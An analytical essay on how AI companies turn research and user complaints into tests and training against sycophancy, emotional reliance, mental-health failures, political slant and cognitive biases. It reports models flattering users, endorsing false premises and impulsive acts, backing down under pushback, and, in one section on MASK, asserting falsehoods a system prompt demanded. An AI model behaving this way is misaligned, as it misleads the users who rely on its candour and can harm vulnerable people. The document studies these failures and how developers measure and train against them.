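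Developers can't always detect sycophancy by reading the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became sycophantic from training on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected one (5.93% against 6.41%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. The signal seems to have been spread thinly over many examples and to have depended on which two models wrote the answers. Someone checking such data for flattery would find little to remove, so they would have to test the trained model. This is a practical reason why training, at least against sycophancy, might wait for an evaluation.

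### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In OpenAI's release process, sycophancy had reached only the "described" stage by early 2025. The Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but had no release test for it.

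The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

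Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. As a hypothetical example, suppose the existing reward scores a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.04 in favor of flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 0.06 higher, so training favors it. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, so training reinforces flattery.

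In the release review, the new version scored well on the fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

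The user trial was unlikely to settle the question. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in both training and the trial. This is probably the clearest public example of a company giving less weight to a behavior it didn't score than to those it did, even though its own written rules prohibited the unscored behavior.

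OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law collected users' reports of ChatGPT congratulating them on an absurd business idea or supporting them in stopping their medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

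Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would refine its training techniques to reduce it. The May 2 post-mortem said OpenAI was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgment. If OpenAI has kept this promise, a finding can now stop a release there without a precise score.

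Georgetown Law pointed out that two public tests for sycophancy were available, SycophancyEval and an older test by Perez and colleagues, but even if OpenAI had run both, it might have released the April update anyway. The older test measures whether a model picks the user's side on a multiple-choice question, whereas the April model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The feedback test in SycophancyEval is closer to that behavior, but its score is the difference between the model's comments on work the user likes and on work the user dislikes, so a model that gushed over everything could score close to zero.

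### From complaint to reward signal

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, a little over three months after the rollback. OpenAI had concluded that system prompts are easy to change but affect answers less than post-training does, so it trained the new models with a sycophancy score as a reward. The main model's score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, and the reasoning model scored 0.040, which is 72% below the same baseline.

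The company also measured sycophancy in real conversations during early trials. It was 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with the most recent GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. This is better evidence than the fixed test, because OpenAI sampled replies at random instead of choosing prompts likely to provoke flattery. The baseline is also fairly demanding, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the unusually bad version of GPT-4o. But the figures are preliminary, and OpenAI did all the measuring. A kind of flattery that its graders tend to miss could go undetected in both the fixed test and the real conversations.

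Sycophancy thus went from "described" to "trained on" in one release cycle. Public tests had existed for more than two years before OpenAI had a release test of its own, so packaging the finding as an evaluation was not enough to make it a training target. A score does not seem to have prompted the decision either, since OpenAI announced that it would change its training within days of the rollback, while it was still adding sycophancy to its release tests. OpenAI apparently acted because users complained, with the score providing a way to make the change.

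This counts against the strictest version of the claim but fits the version that also allows for product complaints. Some doubt remains, because OpenAI said only that its deployment process had no sycophancy test, and its researchers may have had an unpublished one.

The earlier research may still have helped. When the complaints came, the behavior already had a name, several tests and a plausible explanation involving user ratings. OpenAI's account of what went wrong closely resembles what Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023. Without that research, a company might have taken longer than three months.

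### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic reached the same point without a comparable scandal. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Limiting the sample to unique users left about 639,000, and a classifier identified 37,657 of those in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. A second classifier checked for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly.

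Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. It made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so the 25% rate comes to roughly 1,100, about a third of all the sycophantic ones. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only the user's side.

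The researchers then looked for triggers. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. This can't be most of the explanation. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback would raise the relationship rate by only about half a percentage point:

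(0.21 − 0.15) × (18% − 9%) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships is 16 points higher than the overall rate. Either pushback has a much larger effect when the subject is a relationship, or something else about these conversations matters more. Anthropic suggests that the cause is a combination of pushback and one-sided accounts, and thinks Claude gives way partly because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic.

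Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some experimental support for that idea. They had an automated judge turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into grading rules, then trained a small Llama model on them. After 1,000 training steps, rules that emphasized the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed them. The effect is modest, and the team had deliberately picked values likely to cause problems. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

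To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic wrote synthetic relationship conversations around the patterns it had found, such as a user criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, its document on how Claude should behave. OpenAI had rewarded its models for a low sycophancy score, whereas Anthropic used its sycophancy score to choose the training conversations and rewarded good conduct more broadly.

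The researchers tested the result on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as its own, and had it continue. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on topics that the new exercises didn't cover. Claude Mythos Preview, trained with the same kind of data, also improved.

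Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this improvement came from the new training data. Many things change between one model and the next, and nobody trained a version of Opus 4.7 without the relationship exercises for comparison. The improvement on other topics could mean that the training generalized, or that some unrelated change made the model less sycophantic overall. The test also measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, so the result doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell to 12.5%.

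Even with that caveat, research changed training here, because the company says it built training data from the findings. It is less clear that packaging made the difference. Anthropic was already scoring sycophancy, and probably tracking it, before the study began. Its system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the behaviors it investigated before release. The study added two things that a single overall rate of 9% would not have provided. Its breakdown by topic showed where the problem was worst, and its description of the triggers gave developers something to write exercises about.

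The sycophancy findings also had an advantage that most behavioral findings lack, because Anthropic's own researchers had studied the behavior for more than three years. Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli co-wrote both the 2022 paper on model-written evaluations and the 2026 study, and Esin Durmus co-wrote both the 2026 study and the 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. A company may act on a behavior because the people who study it work there, whatever format their results take. Neither case involves a university finding that became a training target simply because someone turned it into a benchmark.

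### Sycophancy scores in late 2026

Anthropic now routinely measures sycophancy. For the company's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, an investigator model probed each model under study in about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios. A judge model then scored every session on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, which the company defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. The judge scored extreme cases, in which the model encourages a user's delusions, separately. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models.

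An audit this broad can miss a change in one kind of conversation. The judge scores every session for sycophancy, including those where it is unlikely to come up, so the average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a reposted news article about the model's system card, Opus 4.7's audit score for sycophancy was very similar to those of earlier Anthropic models, and expert testers reported that the model still tended to agree under pushback. The article is a weak source, but its account is compatible with the guidance study. The audit's breadth may explain the similar scores, since halving sycophancy in difficult relationship conversations would barely change an average over thousands of mostly unrelated sessions.

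Related behaviors don't always improve when the sycophancy score does. Mythos 5.1 flattered users less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but it was less warm and more of a "wet blanket", a side effect that had also appeared in Sonnet 5. It also did worse than recent Claude models on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. The decline came from cases where an app developer's system prompt instructed it to assert something false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, and the model judged the lie to be fairly harmless. Most people would consider both flattery and such lies dishonest, but only flattery counts as sycophancy under Anthropic's definition.

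OpenAI has built tests for a related problem, emotional reliance. It is one of six categories in a set of tests for users under 18 described in the GPT-6 Astra system card, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI also trained Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships.

Outsiders still find models that give in to users. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* cites a report by UNESCO and University College London in which many models recalled facts about climate change correctly but quickly abandoned them when a user objected. When the journalist made a series of false claims to ChatGPT, it kept to the scientific consensus, then apologized for being "too defensive" after the journalist threatened to delete the account.

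Memory and personalization may be the largest gap in current testing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the grading rules in their training experiment. Earlier conversation with a fictional user also raised it, even when a different user was asking. Long, impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect. A release test that starts every conversation without a history or user profile would miss these effects.

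## Complaints and other product pressure as the second route

A research finding is usually about language models in general, so no single company has to respond to it. But a company that ignores a complaint about its own product can lose customers, harm its reputation or have to pay damages, and the product has managers whose job is to deal with complaints.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that in March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Unlike most complaints, these emails came from delighted users, so someone at the company had to recognize them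 as a warning.

An earlier warning had no such effect on training, as far as anyone has reported. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some staff worried about its more vulnerable users. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over the risks of AI companions in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger's evidence was better than a handful of emails, but the reported outcome was a change of policy. The comparison with 2025 is imperfect, because in 2020 OpenAI had no chatbot of its own to fix.

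### Why companies turn complaints into tests

A company learns from a complaint that something went wrong in particular conversations, but not how common the problem is or whether a fix has worked.

Searching real conversations for the problem is hard because it is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would be real cases.

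OpenAI therefore relies partly on fixed sets of difficult conversations, in which nearly every prompt is relevant. To grade the answers, it writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. It uses these guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so a complaint that leads to such a guide becomes an evaluation and a training target at about the same time.

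The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 followed the same pattern. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when users began to complain, and that the company's main conclusion was that it needed the tests urgently.

### Emotional reliance and mental distress at OpenAI

OpenAI's research on emotional attachment began before the emails to Altman. In 2024, outside testers of a more humanlike voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, and that fall a group of OpenAI's safety researchers began a study with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI published the results on March 21, 2025, in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gave the longer account.

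One part of the project used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional engagement was rare. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a small group had mostly emotional conversations, and these people were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

The other part was a randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less dependence. Impersonal ones tended to increase dependence, especially in heavy users. People who spent the most time with the chatbot each day had the worst outcomes, but they chose how long to use it, so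 lonely people may have used it more.

It is hard to see how a training team could have used these results. The trial measured how people felt, and its clearest warning sign was time spent using ChatGPT, which isn't a property of any particular answer. The researchers also advised against generalizing from the results. Six weeks later, on May 2, such research was still not part of OpenAI's release process, and the company wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

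Press reports mounted over the summer, including a June *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with chatbots had drawn them into delusions. Landymore's *Delusional Thinking* reports that OpenAI answered questions about such cases with the same statement for more than a month. On August 4, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By then the company had worked with more than 90 physicians on rubrics, or grading rules, for long conversations. Three days later, the GPT-5 system card described these problems as particularly hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. OpenAI was still working on its evaluations and wanted reliable benchmarks it could use to make its models safer.

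Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. On August 26, after the *Times* had reported on the suit, OpenAI published a post titled *Helping people when they need it most* (Edwards, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). The post didn't name the family but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases". In it, OpenAI conceded that parts of the model's safety training could degrade over a long conversation, so that a model that first pointed someone to a crisis line might later give an answer it shouldn't. The company also said it was preparing an update to GPT-5. By November, PolitiFact reported, seven more parties had sued.

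OpenAI released the update on October 3 and described it on October 27. More than 170 clinicians contributed to it by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two new sets of test conversations, one for emotional reliance and one for delusions, psychosis and mania.

### What the dates show about cause

The Raine lawsuit can't have started this work, because physicians were already helping to write rubrics at the beginning of August. The research with MIT began even earlier, also without a lawsuit. But that research had been public for only six weeks when OpenAI admitted that it wasn't part of the release process, which is too soon to conclude that OpenAI would never have added it.

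Complaints in the wider sense are a better candidate. The emails, the April flattery and some of the press reports all came before August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI began to understand the problem by combining these with the MIT study. On that account, the research became urgent because of the complaints and helped the company interpret them.

It is unclear whether the lawsuit sped up OpenAI's work. On August 26, OpenAI said that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that the recent cases had made it speak sooner. A week later, it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the work was already underway. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the new model appeared 38 days after the August 26 post, which would be fast for a project that began with the lawsuit. An internal schedule from July would help settle this,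 but OpenAI hasn't published one.

The order of events makes the role of scores clearer, because the finished evaluation came after the decision to act, as it had with sycophancy. OpenAI released the previous version of GPT-5 on August 15, before the two new test sets existed, and scored it on them retrospectively. By then the company had said publicly that it was working on the problem. It must have had some cruder measure earlier, though, since it claimed in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

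### How much the October update changed

OpenAI estimated the fall in inadequate answers in real traffic, had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and ran automated tests on the August and October versions of GPT-5.

| Area | Fall in inadequate answers, real traffic | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Acceptable answers on automated test, August to October |
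|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated tests show the largest improvement. On emotional reliance, they found that bad answers fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%, whereas clinicians saw a reduction of 42%. The gap is more surprising because the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August version of GPT-5 used as the baseline in the automated tests, so the clinicians should have seen the larger improvement.

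Two features of the tests probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any new model would look better on them. The automated grader also applied the company's own taxonomies, which had guided the training. The clinicians used their own judgment, and they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Their figures are probably the best of the three, even though OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and the 39% to 52% reduction they found is still large for a single project.

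Outside tests also found improvement. A Stanford team working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October and found that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave more specific advice. The MIT lab found a marked improvement in simulated crises, but the model still did poorly when users talked about feeling addicted to chatbots.

The Stanford team's main criticism was that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI had admitted in August that long conversations were a weakness, and its later work shows how the details of a complaint can shape a test. In October the company reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of long, difficult conversations. On February 27, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations and reported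 that a California court had combined several of the lawsuits into one proceeding. By May, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up gradually, and safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% on its internal test.

The simulated conversations are a stricter test than the fixed ones because a second model plays a difficult user and reacts to whatever ChatGPT writes, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card for the August 2026 update reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on the self-harm version than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway because a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad answers. That decision may have been reasonable, but it means these tests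 are "tracked" and "trained on" with no public case of one blocking a launch.

### Political slant

Much of the pressure over political slant came from the US government. Academic researchers had been giving chatbots political questionnaires since about 2023, often reporting answers that leaned left. In July 2025 a Trump administration executive order barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" in the systems the government bought. Developers could now lose federal business over a behavior that had until then mostly been a research topic and a source of bad press.

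OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) followed on October 9. It described a months-long effort to turn the company's principles into "a measurable signal". The evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic that range from emotionally charged conservative wording through neutral to emotionally charged liberal wording. A grader scores answers on five kinds of bias, and OpenAI wanted this breakdown so it could pursue "targeted behavioral fixes". According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-5 stayed mostly neutral on balanced or mildly slanted prompts. On charged ones it sometimes offered personal opinions, gave one side of an issue or amplified the user's rhetoric, and strongly liberal prompts caused this more than conservative ones.

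Anthropic trains Claude for even-handedness and published its own evaluation of the trait in late 2025. OpenAI certainly tracks its models' slant and probably trains on it, but its wording about training is vaguer.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggests that the timing of OpenAI's test may not be a coincidence, given how much the federal government spends on technology. This is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI was building on an update it had published in July, the month of the order, and may have begun the work earlier. The stronger evidence for product pressure is that the academic measurements had been available long before either company published a test of this kind. Even that is only suggestive, because questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how a chatbot handles an angry user's question about immigration, and the companies may have wanted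 a better test before publishing anything.

### Harms that users enjoy

People complain about a product only when they are unhappy with it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a harm that pleases the person it affects. The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026, following a preprint in October 2025.

Some researchers have studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's conduct. Earlier tests can miss it because they mostly measured agreement with explicit claims. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model has disagreed with the user's claim but still flattered the user.

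The first study tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three kinds of prompts. Another model judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers excluded replies that took no clear position.

| Prompts | Number | Models affirmed the user | People affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people | 39% |
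| Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | no figure given |

The main result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio can't be calculated from the 0% baseline for the Reddit posts. That baseline is zero because the sample included only posts where the community had ruled against each post's author, so it doesn't describe how people usually respond.

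Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where most readers had thought the person was wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The sycophantic model in that experiment endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

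After the live chat, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed these effects.

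People rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the effect might come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people the model affirmed may have deserved it. The participants were all in the United States, and they reported their intentions after one conversation, which may not predict what they later did.

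Even so, the results show a weakness in relying on complaints. Someone who leaves a chat convinced that a quarrel was all their partner's fault has no reason to press the thumbs-down button. The partner might object, but wasn't in the conversation and may never learn of it. A company that judges by ratings and return visits would count the exchange as a success. Users did complain about GPT-4o in April 2025, but its flattery was easy to notice because it praised absurd business ideas.

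Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem and suggest that regulators could require behavioral audits before release. They may be too pessimistic about companies. In spring 2026, Anthropic looked for sycophancy in relationship advice and trained against it, though no scandal had prompted it to. It needed its own measure to do this because its users would not supply one.

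Framing effects are hard to complain about for a different reason. A user sees only one answer and can't know that another wording would have changed it. The severity of the harm also affects how much pressure a company faces. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having a crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases the *Times* found put more pressure on OpenAI than even a large number of slightly worse decisions about health or money would have.

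### The protests over GPT-4o

Product pressure can also push a company toward the behavior that researchers warn about. OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, to flatter less and to push back against delusions. Some users protested that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) describes online communities that had formed around the older model's warmth, including one for people who regarded a chatbot as their partner.

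These complaints had everything that made the others effective. They were about a named product, came from people who might leave, and reached the managers responsible for keeping them. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be more of a friend again. He said users would be able to choose its personality and adults could have erotic conversations with it. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He warned that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

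A company might be able to satisfy such users without making its model more sycophantic. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone alone didn't make people more convinced that they were right. But warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate in practice. In research from the Oxford Internet Institute, cited by NYU Stern, training models to be warmer made them less reliable.

On November 12, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational than its earlier chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that the review before release now included the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. The model did slightly worse on both than the October version, though better than the August one. In the trial with real users, the model also seemed slightly worse on emotional reliance but slightly better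 on mental health, though such conversations are so rare that neither difference was statistically reliable. The document does not link the lower scores to the demand for a warmer chatbot, and the more conversational style was not the only change. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

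## Findings that name no training lever

A score or a complaint can show a developer that a model behaves badly. To train it to behave better, the developer also has to know which answers to prefer, because every training method pushes a model toward some answers and away from others. Psychologists who study models often show that an answer shifts in some situation, but not what the answer should have been, why it shifted, or whether it would also shift in other tasks.

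### What each lever needs

| Lever | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | A way to find the text that causes the behavior, or new text that would counteract it |
| Example answers | Prompts, each with a complete good answer |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to the same prompt, and a verdict on which is better |
| Reward signal | A grader that can score any answer the model might write |
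| System prompt | An instruction that the model can follow in every conversation |
| Internal activations | Contrasting examples that reveal which numbers inside the model go with the behavior |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. A developer can shift some of them while the model answers, without retraining it. A developer can also train a reward model on preference pairs, or use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model itself on the pairs.

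Training on example answers, preference pairs or reward signals can work even if nobody knows why the model misbehaves. The cause matters more when the developer changes pretraining data or activations, because they have to find the source of the behavior first. But every lever requires a decision about what the model should do instead.

### Cognitive biases have plenty of tests

Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgment, first documented in people by psychologists. Developers seem to have done little about them in models, and lack of a test can't be the reason. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) published 30,000 automatically scored tests, which cover 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, with five variations of each combination. They ran the tests on 20 models and found every bias in at least some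 of them. They chose the biases by counting how many management publications mentioned each one. That makes sense for studying managers' decisions, but a developer would also want to know which biases harm users most.

*The Bias is in the Details* reports that models gave the biased answer 17.8% to 57.3% of the time on tests built from 220 scenarios that researchers wrote with psychologists. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased the tendency to blame people's character for behavior with other causes, by up to 8.8%. The scoring marks answers as biased or unbiased, whether or not they are correct.

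The answer a developer should train a model to give instead varies widely across the paper's illustrations. In one, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, so a developer could simply reward that choice.

In another, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other dress pants and a shirt. Guessing that the person in dress pants is the therapist counts as biased, because either person could be the therapist. But clothes are evidence about people's jobs, and the guess is probably right. A model trained to avoid it would learn to ignore evidence.

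A third offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so taking the sure 100 counts as biased, though it may be the sensible choice for someone who can't afford to lose 50.

### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated biases in preferences, such as disliking losses more than one likes equal gains, from biases in beliefs, such as expecting a coin to land tails after a run of heads. They put six preference questions and ten belief questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. The table shows each company's largest recent model at the time.

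| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs but more human-like, and so less rational, about preferences. Among the older models, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two belief questions, and Claude 2 was mostly human-like on only one preference question. All these models are now more than two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

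The split makes sense because developers already have a lever for biased beliefs. Probability theory gives belief questions right answers, so training models to be correct in general also trains against those biases. Preference questions have no such right answers. In the first of one classic pair, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both times, you can have $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and gamble in the second.

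A developer could reward a model for choosing the same way both times, but it is harder to decide which choice to reward. Bini and colleagues count only the sure option as rational and put a model that gambles both times in a category called "other". But expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows people to like risk. A user also wants more than consistency from financial advice. If a client hates losses, an adviser might reasonably respect that instead of correcting it.

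The researchers also tried to reduce the biases with prompts. One sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help on the three questions where they tried it. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on these biases, with a warning not to make the same mistakes, reduced rational answers by about 29%.

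A bias may also appear in only some versions of a task. When the larger models predicted the next value of a random series from a chart, their forecasts were close to rational. When they predicted five steps ahead, their forecasts overstated how long past values would persist, as people's forecasts do. A developer who tested only next-value forecasts would have missed this bias.

### Where the biases come from

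Bini and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like, but they didn't test this. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested a related question on smaller models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's, repeated each run with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared example answers.

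Even so, removing the biases may not require new pretraining data. For three of the biases, the paper gives scores before and after the original example-answer training, on a scale from −1 to 1. The pretrained models all scored within 0.1 of zero, but after that training one score reached 0.53. Pretraining may determine which biases a model is disposed to have, but the later training brought these out. Neither set of example answers was designed to reduce bias. Wei and colleagues did reduce sycophancy with examples designed for that purpose.

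### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are said to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Psychologists have long reported that people who write an essay against their own views move toward the essay's position, especially if they feel they chose to write it. The researchers had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to rate him, telling it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge.

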